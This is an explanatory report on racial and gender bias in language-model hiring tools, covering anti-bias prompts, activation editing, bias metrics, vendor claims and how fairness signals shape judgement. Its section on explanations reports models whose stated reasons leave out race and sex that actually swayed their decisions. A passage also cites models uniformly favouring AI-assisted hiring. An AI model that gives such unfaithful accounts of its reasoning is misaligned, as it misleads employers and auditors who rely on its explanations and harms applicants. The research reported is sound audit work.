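Every prompt in the study contained an anti-bias instruction, which may have narrowed the gaps somewhat, but the study can't show by how much. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compared results for Japanese résumés with and without an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and sex. Women's advantage was 0.162 points out of 10 without the instruction and 0.137 with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, though the confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to about 40%. Redacting the name removed nearly all of the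 advantage.

Anti-bias prompts have done a little better in tests outside hiring. *RupeeBias* (2026) added a one-sentence fairness instruction to requests for economic guidance in India. The instruction reduced bias in most models but increased it in GLM-5.1, which had favoured Black candidates and women in Gao and colleagues' audit. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), such instructions made recommendations fairer overall, but some over-adjusted, for example by steering women towards news about women's empowerment.

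### Explanations that leave out race and sex

An employer may not be able to catch a model's bias by reading its explanations. In tests where commercial models produced biased outcomes, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for any mention of race or sex, and had GPT-4o review it as well, but found none. They also found none when they looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name changed.

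In one example, Claude read the same résumé from a military IT specialist under two names. It recommended an interview for Tamika Williams despite problems with the format, calling government experience transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, citing the outdated format and the lack of experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who couldn't compare the two, and recruiters never get that comparison with real applicants.

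Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automatically searched seven models for such unmentioned influences, using Karvonen and Marks's résumé dataset. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the decisions that the influence changed. By this standard, five models had an unmentioned bias towards women and five towards candidates with typically Black names, of about 3–5 percentage points.

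Arcuschin and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because their statistical tests were strict. But results that pass a strict test tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated, so the true gaps may be smaller. The agreement in direction is better evidence than the exact sizes.

Some models mention race more often than others. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often remarked on what a name suggested about a candidate's background. For one concept related to race, it did so in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Auditors can read these remarks, but the presence or absence of one doesn't prove whether race affected the decision.

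### Moving race and sex to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's alternative is to change how the model processes a résumé. A language model works through a text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some concepts correspond to a direction in these activations, so that texts about women, for example, tend to lie further along it than texts about men. The method, affine concept editing, uses this as follows:

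1. Run the model on short invented texts about people of each group, taken from an earlier study by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, so that a few very variable ones don't dominate, and scale the whole list to a length of 1. This gives the direction, u.
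3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation, v, to that midpoint:

new activation = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average position is 6 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, so the midpoint is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 2.5 both move to 4, and the rest of each activation stays the same. At every layer, the model applies one such edit for race and another for sex.

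The simpler option is to set the position to zero. In this example, zero is below both groups' averages, so the change might produce values that rarely occur in the model otherwise. The two Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers after this change.

Unlike adding points to one group's score, the edit doesn't require knowing which group the model favours, because it moves both groups to the same place.

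### What the edit changed

The researchers tested the edit on four open models with the anti-bias instructions still in the prompt. The table shows the results with Meta's description, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap, before → after (points) | Share of candidates accepted, before → after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
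|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → 0.6 | 40% → 33% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → 0.5 | 80% → 79% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83% → 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 54% → 67% | −3.7 |

Across all the settings, the average gap for race or sex stayed below 2.5 points, but single instructions produced larger gaps. When asked to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it. The averages are smaller partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

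The edit also worked when the résumé had no name. Karvonen and Marks gave anonymous résumés a line about belonging to a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) and two mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). Mistral Small and Gemma 3 12B favoured the candidates from the Black colleges by nearly 8 points on average, and the edit cut this gap to about 2 points or less. The gap probably reflected race more than college prestige, because an edit built from examples about race reduced it so much. The edit therefore has an advantage over redaction, which removes only the cues someone has thought to look for.

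The paper doesn't fully explain the acceptance rates in the table, which Karvonen and Marks say mainly reflect the correction of bias. In Mistral Small, the gap closed because Black candidates' acceptance rate fell from 46% to 33%, while White candidates' rate stayed at about 33%. In Gemma 3 12B, both groups ended at 67%, well above the higher of their old rates, which was 59% for Black candidates. Closing a gap can't by itself raise both groups above that rate, so the edit must have changed something else about how the model judges candidates. An employer would need to reset its threshold and check whether the model still picks suitable people, which MMLU doesn't measure.

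### Other models and other traits

No independent team seems to have repeated the edit in hiring, on either the original four models or newer ones. Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed the bias but did not test the edit. Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan had earlier used a different method to erase race from two smaller models. It cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

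Related experiments give some reason for caution about editing a model's internals. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), switching off one set of internal features reduced racial bias by 34%, but switching off a set chosen by another method increased it by over 95%. One edit aimed at education reduced racial and gender bias by about 9% each but increased bias about education by 76%.

An edit may also leave other traces of the trait, a problem similar to leakage in résumés. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several ways of switching the gender represented inside Llama 2. After the simpler edits, a new classifier could still recover the original gender 89–99% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. Those edits pushed activations towards the other gender rather than to a midpoint, so the figures don't apply directly to Karvonen and Marks's method.

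But a difference inside the model doesn't always affect its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that three small models represented candidates' expertise differently depending on race and sex, yet showed no significant gap between groups in hiring rates. When the researchers artificially shifted the representation of expertise, the hiring rates changed. So the differences could matter under another prompt, although nobody has shown that they do.

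The edit also needs a direction for each trait. Karvonen and Marks built directions only for race (Black and White candidates) and gender (men and women). They did not test age, disability or pregnancy, so their results don't show whether the edit would reduce the penalty for older candidates that Bone and colleagues found in all ten post-trained models. Someone could build an age direction from texts about older and younger people, but they would also need to test its side effects.

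Most employers couldn't apply the edit themselves because it requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. Those companies could apply it, or an employer could run an open model on its own computers.

The tests also differed from real hiring. They covered only IT jobs, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and no one was hired. The commercial models in the study had only the anti-bias prompts, so an employer that takes the study as support for its current tool should check whether that tool contains the edit.

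## Do measures of biased language predict biased decisions?

Measures of biased language have mostly failed to predict which models will make biased decisions, and in one recent test they identified the wrong group. Employers can still use them to decide where to look for a problem, especially when measuring text that a recruiter or a screening model will read.

Karvonen and Marks judged their edit by how often the edited models recommended an interview. Much of the research on debiasing relies instead on language measures, which are easier to obtain. These score words, a model's internal representations or the text it writes. Examples include the share of agentic words in an advertisement and the positivity of a summary. Decision measures, such as the impact ratio, compare what happens to people. Researchers often call bias in language intrinsic and bias in decisions extrinsic, although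 they disagree about where to draw the line.

### Word association tests

The best-known language measure is the word embedding association test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. It imitates a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words such as "woman" and "family". It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that matching software compares, and starts by calculating an association for each word:

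association = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.40 to words such as "he" and "brother" and 0.30 to words such as "she" and "sister". Its association with men relative to women is the difference, 0.10. If "nurse" has similarities of 0.25 and 0.40, its association is −0.15, and the difference between the two occupations is 0.25. The full test compares two lists of words in the same way and divides the result by how much the associations vary from word to word. A score of zero means that the two lists are equally associated with men relative to women.

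Caliskan's team used the test to show that embeddings contain human stereotypes. Other researchers then began using it to judge whether a system was biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked whether the test was valid for that purpose. They made embeddings more or less stereotyped, built an application on each version, and compared the test score with the application's gap in accuracy between groups. One application identified whom a pronoun referred to, and the other detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

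Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no correlation between association test scores and bias in the application that held in every setting. The clearest positive correlation was moderate and appeared with only one of the two types of embedding, in the pronoun task, which uses many of the same career words as the association test. For hate speech in English, the correlation for one accuracy measure was positive when the researchers altered finished embeddings and negative when they altered the training data. An engineer who improved the test score could therefore have made the application fairer, less fair or neither.

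This result is now mostly of historical interest. The embeddings gave each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a language model calculates a new list each time the word appears. Also, neither application was related to hiring.

In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues tested three debiasing methods on BERT and a related model, measuring bias in the models' language with an association test and a fill-in-the-blank test. One method greatly improved BERT's score on the association test but worsened its score on the fill-in-the-blank test, and another did the reverse. A classifier could still find gender information in the debiased representations, much as classifiers find it in redacted résumés. The researchers then used the models to predict people's occupations from the online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected, and to detect toxic comments.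 None of the three methods consistently made these decisions fairer on its own.

Short tests of chatbots have been no better at predicting bias. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) gave seven models three standard tests of gender stereotypes about jobs. In one, the models had to say whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. The models then wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary software users and exercises for English learners. The model with the least bias on the standard tests was no more likely than one picked at random to show the least bias in its writing.

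Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the realistic tasks produced text rather than decisions. But bias in one realistic task was also largely unrelated to bias in the others. If bias in a model's bedtime stories doesn't predict bias in the user profiles it writes, neither is likely to predict bias in its decisions about who gets an interview.

### Stereotyped answers, decisions that favour women

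A measure of biased language can even predict the wrong direction of bias in decisions. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six decision models, which give a probability for each of a fixed set of options so that software can act on the top one. On a common benchmark, all six preferred stereotyped sentences about gender to anti-stereotyped ones in 64–77% of cases. But in yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, five of the six significantly favoured women, although an auditor might have expected the opposite from the benchmark results.

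The effect on decisions was small. Women's average probability of a favourable answer was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than men's, and changing a man to a woman altered 1–3.5% of the top answers. But the direction matches the recent hiring audits in which models favoured women. The benchmark measures associations rather than decisions, so a model can associate nursing with women and still be slightly more likely to approve a woman's application.

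Havinga also found that acting on a model's most likely answer can turn a mild preference into a strong one, much as forcing a choice between equal résumés does. When Cloudflare's model had no clue to the gender of the child who wrote a phrase, it gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy". When its most likely answer was either "girl" or "boy", that answer was "girl" 89% of the time.

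### Equal averages, unequal shortlists

A similar problem arises when an employer has only a few interview places. Suppose a model scores ten applicants:

- men: 90, 80, 69, 61 and 50
- women: 76, 73, 70, 67 and 64

Both groups average 70, so an audit that compares average scores will find no bias. The employer interviews the highest scorers.

| Interview places | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
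|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 for women |
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.6 for men |

The men's scores are more spread out, so men take both places on a two-person shortlist and are also the only two candidates rejected when the shortlist is long.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether bias measures predict unequal selection. They had ten open models score résumés for four jobs. They then repeatedly formed pools of eight candidates, one man and one woman from each of four racial groups, and selected the highest scorers. Finally, they compared the gap in selection rates with several common measures of bias.

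The difference in average scores barely predicted the selection gap for résumés, with a correlation of 0.13. In a second task, grading essays, the correlation was 0.89. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that averages were a poor predictor for résumés because the scores were lopsided and had more extreme values, which affect a shortlist far more than they affect an average.

They recommend a measure that compares every possible pair of one man and one woman. It is the share of pairs in which the man scores higher minus the share in which the woman does. Its correlation with the selection gap for résumés was 0.86. This is partly to be expected, because the measure is calculated from the same ranking that decides the shortlist. It can also miss a disparity among the top candidates. In the example above, the man scores higher in 12 of the 25 pairs and the woman in 13, so the result is −0.04, or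 almost no bias, even though a shortlist of two contains no women.

The experiment used artificial pools and models that are now old, so the exact correlations may not apply to current tools. But if the average score from the hiring task itself can miss an unequal shortlist, a test of word associations is much less likely to detect one.

### Résumé summaries written by models

When a recruiter reads a model's summary instead of the résumé, the model's language can directly affect the decision. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a model passed a standard test of equal performance across groups, but its use led to fewer Black and Hispanic candidates being selected than white candidates.

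Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, had six models summarise résumés that differed in names and in activities suggesting the candidate's background. They compared the summaries' length, readability, positivity, subjectivity and regard for the candidate, and used a preference study with HR staff to check that these measures reflected differences people cared about. Changing the race signals produced statistically significant differences in up to 20% of tests, compared with 3% for gender. These percentages don't show how large the differences were.

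The same team found that embedding models used to search for suitable résumés were much more sensitive to name changes. When a name was changed to suggest another race or sex, nearly half of the résumés in the top five dropped out of it. But typing errors or missing line breaks sometimes had a comparable effect, so general instability explained much of the change. White women were favoured most often in one model and White men in another. The team tested searching and summarising separately, so they can't say whether differences in the summaries would have changed who was selected.

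Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) connected summaries to decisions in *Bias in the Tails*, although models made the decisions as well as the summaries. They generated nearly a million summaries with four models, giving each résumé eight names that suggested different combinations of race and sex. Every summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the candidate's fit for the job.

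Average tone differed by less than 0.01 across the eight groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rare large differences were in the fourth sentence. For one chief executive's job, the summary under an Asian woman's name described an "ability to direct staff", while the one under a Black man's name listed "staff management". A classifier that scores how strongly text presents someone as taking charge gave the woman's sentence 0.08 and the man's 0.90. Both sentences sound positive, so a check of tone would not detect the difference.

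Two models then rated each candidate's fit from 1 to 10. The table shows how often a candidate's rating varied by at least two points depending on the name, for summaries written by Google's Gemma.

| What the rating model read | Rated by GPT-4o-mini | Rated by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Ratings based on the fourth sentence alone were much less stable than ratings based on the résumé, but ratings based on the whole summary were almost as stable. Since a recruiter would normally see the whole summary, the typical risk is smaller than the middle row suggests. The risk was greater for the tenth of candidates whose fourth sentences differed most in how far they presented the person as taking charge. For these candidates, ratings of the whole summary varied by two points or more in 15.2% of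 cases, about twice the rate for ratings of the résumé.

Names were also not the main source of the instability. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name sharply changed the fourth sentence, rerunning the same name also changed it sharply. Most of these summaries would have been unreliable for any applicant.

The results also show a weakness in decision measures. Some racial groups scored consistently higher than others when the models rated the résumés directly, but this pattern almost disappeared when the models read only the fourth sentence. An audit of impact ratios would probably have found nothing wrong in that case. An individual could still miss an interview because of their name, even though every group did equally well overall. Such a system has outcome-level fairness but fails the counterfactual résumé test.

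### Evidence that stereotypes carry over

Some language measures do predict decisions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the association test for chatbots. The test gives a model a mixed list of words, such as seven about weddings and seven about offices, and asks it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. If the model gives Julia five of the wedding words and Ben six of the office words, its score is 5/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.57. An even split scores 0 and a perfectly stereotyped one scores 1.

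In one decision task, GPT-4 invented a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial post more often. Yet on a standard benchmark of stereotyped questions, GPT-4 had 98% of the time correctly answered that there was not enough information.

In GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.7. That would raise a 50% probability to 73%. The new test also predicted decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did.

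This result has a serious weakness, because Bai and colleagues paired each score with a decision by having GPT-4 complete both tasks in the same prompt, one after the other. After writing "Julia" beside every wedding word, the model may have put her in charge of the wedding workshop because of those earlier answers. An employer that runs an association test separately from résumé screening may see a weaker relationship. The decision task also required GPT-4 to divide two roles between two people, and it showed less bias when it considered one person at a time. The score may also depend on the model's settings, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering selectively reduces this kind of bias.

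A more direct test is to remove a stereotype and see whether decisions improve. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues did this with three small open models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025). They used questions such as whether women or men often have difficulty repaying a loan. Their training lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised that of the other, and penalised any remaining gap between the two probabilities. It also penalised changes in responses to neutral prompts. With a simpler version that lacked the gap penalty, two of the models gave the opposite stereotyped answer almost every time.

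The researchers then trained the models on three standard datasets to predict whether a person had a job, earned more than $50,000 or was a good credit risk. The last three columns show the difference between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

| Model | Stereotype gap (0 to 1), before → after | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.56 → 0.06 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
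| Gemma 2 | 0.61 → 0.09 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.42 → 0.03 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The prediction gap shrank in eight of the nine cases. Across three measures of fairness, 23 of 27 comparisons improved, and accuracy did not change significantly. This is evidence that removing stereotypes can help, and it goes against the older findings.

But the improvements were mostly small. The stereotype gap fell by 85–93%, while the average prediction gap fell only from 15.9 to 15.1 points. The statistical test counted how many comparisons improved, not by how much. The income gap probably persisted because, after debiasing, the models trained on records in which more men than women earned over $50,000.

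Arzaghi and colleagues also used the models only to produce embeddings, from which a simpler program made the predictions. They combined the stereotype training with a second method, adding a copy of each training example with the person's sex reversed. Together, the two methods cut the employment gap from 7–8 points to about 1.5, while either alone left it above 5. The combination did little to reduce the income gap, and for credit it left larger gaps than the reversed copies alone.

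None of these tasks involved ranking applicants or choosing whom to hire. The study covered only men and women, and its data were short lists of facts such as age and working hours. A résumé gives a model far more text to interpret, so the effect in hiring could be larger or smaller.

### When a language measure is useful

A language measure is most useful before an employer has any decisions to count. An employer that plans to use a model to summarise applications can have it summarise each résumé twice under the same name and compare the sentences that assess the candidate. Based on Nghiem and colleagues' figures, this would flag roughly three-quarters of the résumés whose assessment changes sharply with the name, without anyone needing to know an applicant's race. A recruiter could then read the flagged résumés in full. If a model strongly associates women with clerical work, the employer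 also has a reason to test its screening separately for clerical and managerial jobs.

A good score on a measure of biased language can't show that a tool is fair, because the score doesn't account for how the employer will use the tool. Suppose two employers use the same model to score the ten applicants in the shortlist example. The employer with two interview places selects no women, and the employer with four selects as many women as men. Any measure of the model's language would be the same for both employers.

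## Why is debiased text taken as proof of fairness?

People take debiased text as proof of fairness mainly because they can read a job advertisement, but only the employer has the records of whom it rejected. Experiments have found that visible signs of fairness, such as a diversity statement, make people trust an employer more and can make them less willing to see discrimination. Almost none of this research tested debiased hiring text itself, so most of it suggests only by analogy that such text has the same effects.

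### The missing steps

The inference usually goes like this: the text was biased, the tool removed the flagged terms, so the hiring is fair. It needs at least three more premises:

- The flagged terms were affecting who applied or who was selected.
- Removing them undid that effect.
- Nothing else in the process treats comparable people differently.

The field studies of advertisements give the first premise little support, and tests of screening models have often contradicted the third. Initialized Capital's *How Lever Got to 50-50 Women and Men* (2017) gives an example of the third premise failing with human interviewers. Jordan Leonard, who worked in sales at the recruiting software company Lever, wrote that sales advertisements were full of phrases like "shark" and "hunter mentality". At interviews, more than one company told her that it strongly preferred college athletes. Deleting "shark"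 from the advertisements would not change that preference.

Advice to employers tends to skip these premises. Catalyst recommends adopting a language model's suggested edits, "ensuring that the job description appeals to candidates from a variety of backgrounds", though it warns on the same page that AI without careful oversight can amplify human bias. Lever's *How to Improve Gender Diversity in the Workplace* tells employers to remove gender bias from job descriptions on the grounds that men apply when they are 60% qualified and women only when they are 100% qualified. Even if that were true, it would be a reason to change the listed qualifications, not the adjectives. Changing the listed qualifications at Uber left women's share of applicants about the same.

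Several technology companies also claim that their "inclusive writing platforms" debias advertisements and attract diverse candidates, according to the INFORMS press release *New Research Finds Altering Language of Job Descriptions May Not Help Organizations* (2023). The release announced Castilla and Rho's finding that such wording makes almost no practical difference to who applies.

Catalyst suggests that wording could affect later decisions, because interviewers who have read "dominant" in the job description may start judging candidates on dominance. This is plausible, but Catalyst cites no study of it.

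### A sales team that went from 21% to 42% women

Leela Srinivasan's account of Lever's sales team is an example of this inference. When she joined Lever as chief marketing officer in 2015, women made up 21% of the team, and a year later they made up 42%. In an article published by SHRM, she partly credits a tool Lever had built to check job descriptions for biased language. According to the same article, Lever had also started writing "impact descriptions", which tell applicants what they would accomplish in their first months instead of listing the background they need.

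Lever changed much more than that. Initialized Capital, one of its investors, lists nine measures, and neutral wording is only part of one of them. Lever also:

- added an interview in which candidates work on a project with the team
- stopped accepting "culture fit" as a reason to reject someone
- changed its pay policy so that it didn't reward aggressive negotiators
- sponsored diversity events run by other organisations

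In SHRM's *Build an Inclusive Culture Before Recruiting for Diversity*, Lever's chief executive, Sarah Nahm, gives a different explanation for what seems to be the same rise and doesn't mention the wording tool. She recalls that only one woman was closing sales as an account executive. The company published that woman's story on all its channels, and a year later the sales team was about half women.

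The numbers are also probably small, since Lever had about 100 employees. The article doesn't give the size of the sales team, but a team of 19 that went from four women to eight would produce the same percentages.

Even with a larger team, a change in its make-up wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The ratio of women to men could have risen from 0.27 to 0.72 because more women applied, because Lever selected a larger share of the women who applied, or because men left. The wording of an advertisement most directly affects how many women apply.

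To credit the tool, Lever would have needed to compare similar vacancies advertised at the same time with and without it. Lever could have randomly chosen which postings the tool edited, kept the requirements and interviews the same, and recorded how many men and women applied and passed each stage. A company with 100 employees has far too few vacancies for this experiment, but Lever had more than 1,000 corporate customers, so it might have been able to use their postings.

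Evidence from other companies makes it unlikely that wording explains most of Lever's rise. That rise, 21 percentage points, is more than five times the largest gain in women's share of applicants on Get on Board.

### What vendors claim and disclose

Companies that sell screening tools make similar claims about their products. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) searched the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019, including white papers and webinars. These vendors sold assessments, such as questionnaires, games and automatically analysed video interviews, so the study isn't about rewriting text.

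| What the vendor's public material included | Vendors (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Any mention of bias | 15 |
| Compliance or adverse impact in its own assessments | 7 |
| The four-fifths rule by name | 3 |

Some of the 15 mentioned bias only as a problem with human recruiters. PredictiveHire told customers that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable", and said it fixed adverse impact when it found any, but didn't explain how. HireVue and pymetrics gave more detail. They tested a model for adverse impact, removed features that correlated strongly with a protected trait or reduced their weight, and tested the model again.

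Most of the websites didn't make clear whether the vendor had checked that its assessment predicted job performance. Good&Co, the main exception, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality test but nothing similar for the algorithm that used the results to recommend candidates for "culture fit". This matters because a useless test can select every group at the same rate. Tossing a coin for each applicant would give an impact ratio close to 1 in a large pool. People Managing People's *Your AI Won't Show Up for the Deposition*, an opinion piece in a trade publication, argues that several tools with a reputation for neutrality are balanced because they can't tell qualified candidates from unqualified ones.

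Raghavan and colleagues argue that precise mathematical definitions of fairness have given vague claims about "de-biasing" more credibility than they deserve. Their study looked only at vendors' public statements, so some vendors may have done more testing than they disclosed. Practices may also have changed since 2019.

The newer TARAI Index is a public database of more than 100 recruiting products. For each product, it records what the AI automates, what the vendor promises and how clearly the vendor explains the technology. All of this comes from marketing material, so the index can show what vendors claim about bias but not whether the claims are true.

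Auditors also publish favourable figures. Warden AI, which audits hiring tools, found in 2025 that 85% of the models it assessed produced equitable outcomes between groups, and that 95% gave consistent results when it altered details such as names, according to HRreview's *AI hiring tools outperform humans on fairness metrics, study shows*. An auditing company has an interest in the market for these tools, and vendors that agree to an audit may have better products than those that don't. If both percentages cover the same models, at least 10% of the models passed the consistency test but still produced unequal outcomes, so passing that test alone isn't enough to show that a model is fair.

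Some of these claims may break consumer-protection law. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate "bias-free" marketing of hiring tools, according to the law firm Venable (2024).

An employer that asks a chatbot whether to use AI in hiring is unlikely to get a neutral answer. *BiasLab* (2026) tested which side language models take on workplace questions and found that they uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. It recommends that employers not rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to adopt AI hiring tools.

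### How signs of fairness change people's judgement

The most direct evidence on debiased text is the Laboratoria survey, in which neutral wording improved women's opinion of a company's culture. But the survey didn't test whether neutral wording makes anyone overlook discrimination.

Kaiser, Major and colleagues tested that possibility with other signs of fairness in *Presumed Fair* (2013). In their first experiment, 245 White Americans read about an invented investment company. Some saw its mission statement, and others saw a similar "diversity statement" that also mentioned diversity and non-discrimination. Participants also saw one of two sets of promotion figures or none. In one set, the company had promoted 25% of White staff and 25% of minority staff, and in the other, 28% of White staff and 10% of minority staff.

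The diversity statement raised the average rating of how fairly the company treated minorities from 4.33 to 4.63 out of 7. The promotion figures had a larger effect, with an average rating of 5.25 among people who saw equal figures and 3.88 among those who saw unequal ones. When the researchers analysed the three groups separately, the statement had a statistically significant effect only on people who saw no figures. This only weakly supports the claim that a statement keeps people from recognising unequal outcomes they have been shown, but most people who read a job advertisement don't have any figures either.

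The second experiment is better evidence for that claim. The researchers told 66 White men that a company's managers had to attend a training programme called either "Fostering Women's Success" or "Fostering Employee Success". The men then saw a list of 20 male and 20 female applicants with matching qualifications, followed by a shortlist of seven men and three women, which gave an impact ratio for women of 0.43.

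Men who had read about the women's programme thought the company treated women more fairly than the other group did (5.65 out of 7, against 5.05). They were also less inclined to side with women who sued it (2.57 against 3.23), though this difference was only borderline significant. Both groups remembered the shortlist fairly accurately, but they recalled about 15 women among the 40 applicants instead of 20, which would make three or four women out of ten look proportionate.

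From six experiments, Kaiser and colleagues conclude that diversity programmes also make people react more harshly to those who complain of discrimination. In *It's fair for us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues found that women too considered a company fairer to women if it offered diversity training, even when its hiring decisions put women at a disadvantage. The effect seems to depend on how far people already trust the system. In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination*, a company's diversity awards generally had no effect on Latino participants who doubted that society was just.

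Debiased text may have a weaker effect than these programmes. A diversity statement mentions discrimination explicitly, whereas someone who reads "motivated" cannot tell that the first draft said "dominant". The analogy is closer for people who know that the employer uses a debiasing tool, either because it has announced this or because they are its own recruiters.

### When the people deciding feel fair

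Castilla and Benard (2010), in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, studied how a company's stated values affect the people who make its decisions. In the first of three experiments, 229 people, mostly business students with management experience, divided a $1,000 bonus pool among three employees of a fictional company. A man and a woman had equally good performance reviews, and a second man had a weaker one.

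Participants who first read company values that promised fair rewards based on performance gave the man $46 more than the equally good woman. Those who read values that emphasised regular evaluation and managers' discretion gave the woman $51 more. So the statement about merit shifted decisions towards men, but neither group treated the two employees equally. Participants also favoured men under the merit values in the other two experiments.

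Castilla and Benard suggest that people who feel objective become more likely to act on their biases, though they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a recruiter who believes software has already removed the bias may be less careful about their own. But the participants in their study were awarding bonuses, and none used debiased text.

### What judges infer from formal policies

Judges make a similar inference. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analysed 1,024 US federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of formal structures, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to do so when the legal question depended on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's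 intentions.

In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data to examine who won. They counted a judge as deferring to a policy if the judge used it as evidence of non-discrimination without considering whether it worked. Deference appeared in 20–30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999.

In their statistical model, each policy that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the odds of even a partial win for the employee by about two-thirds. One such policy would lower an employee's chance from 43%, the sample average, to about 20%. Policies that judges examined and found adequate had almost the same effect.

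The policies may not have changed judges' minds, because a judge who had already decided for the employer could have cited them afterwards to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the pattern also held when they compared opinions by the same judge. It also held in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges aren't allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour.

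Krieger and colleagues set out the judges' reasoning as a syllogism: employers with formal policies are fair and would not discriminate, this employer has formal policies, so this employer would not discriminate. The inference from debiased text to fairness has the same form, with "debiased advertisements" in place of "formal policies", and the first premise is the weak one in both. But the judges' opinions date from 1999 or earlier, so they can't show how a judge would treat an employer that presented its rewritten advertisements as evidence.

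### When a person makes the final decision

Another common reassurance is that a person, not the software, decides whom to hire. Workday, a large seller of HR software, argued in a discrimination lawsuit that its tools don't make final hiring decisions and don't disproportionately harm any group of applicants, as DeRose (2026) reported for HR Brew.

A human decision is a weak safeguard if people follow the software's advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five men to interview for a job. Four of the men were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes, and in most rounds they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had set in advance.

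The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager. Participants "favoured" White candidates if they picked more White candidates than candidates from the other group.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations for White candidates | How often participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
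| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Completely biased towards the others | 0% | 9% |

The widely quoted figure of 90% therefore applies only to the most extreme advice. The rows for moderate bias are more relevant to real tools, because the researchers based them on how embedding models had ranked résumés. Participants followed that advice almost exactly. Even some of those who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant shifted their choices towards them.

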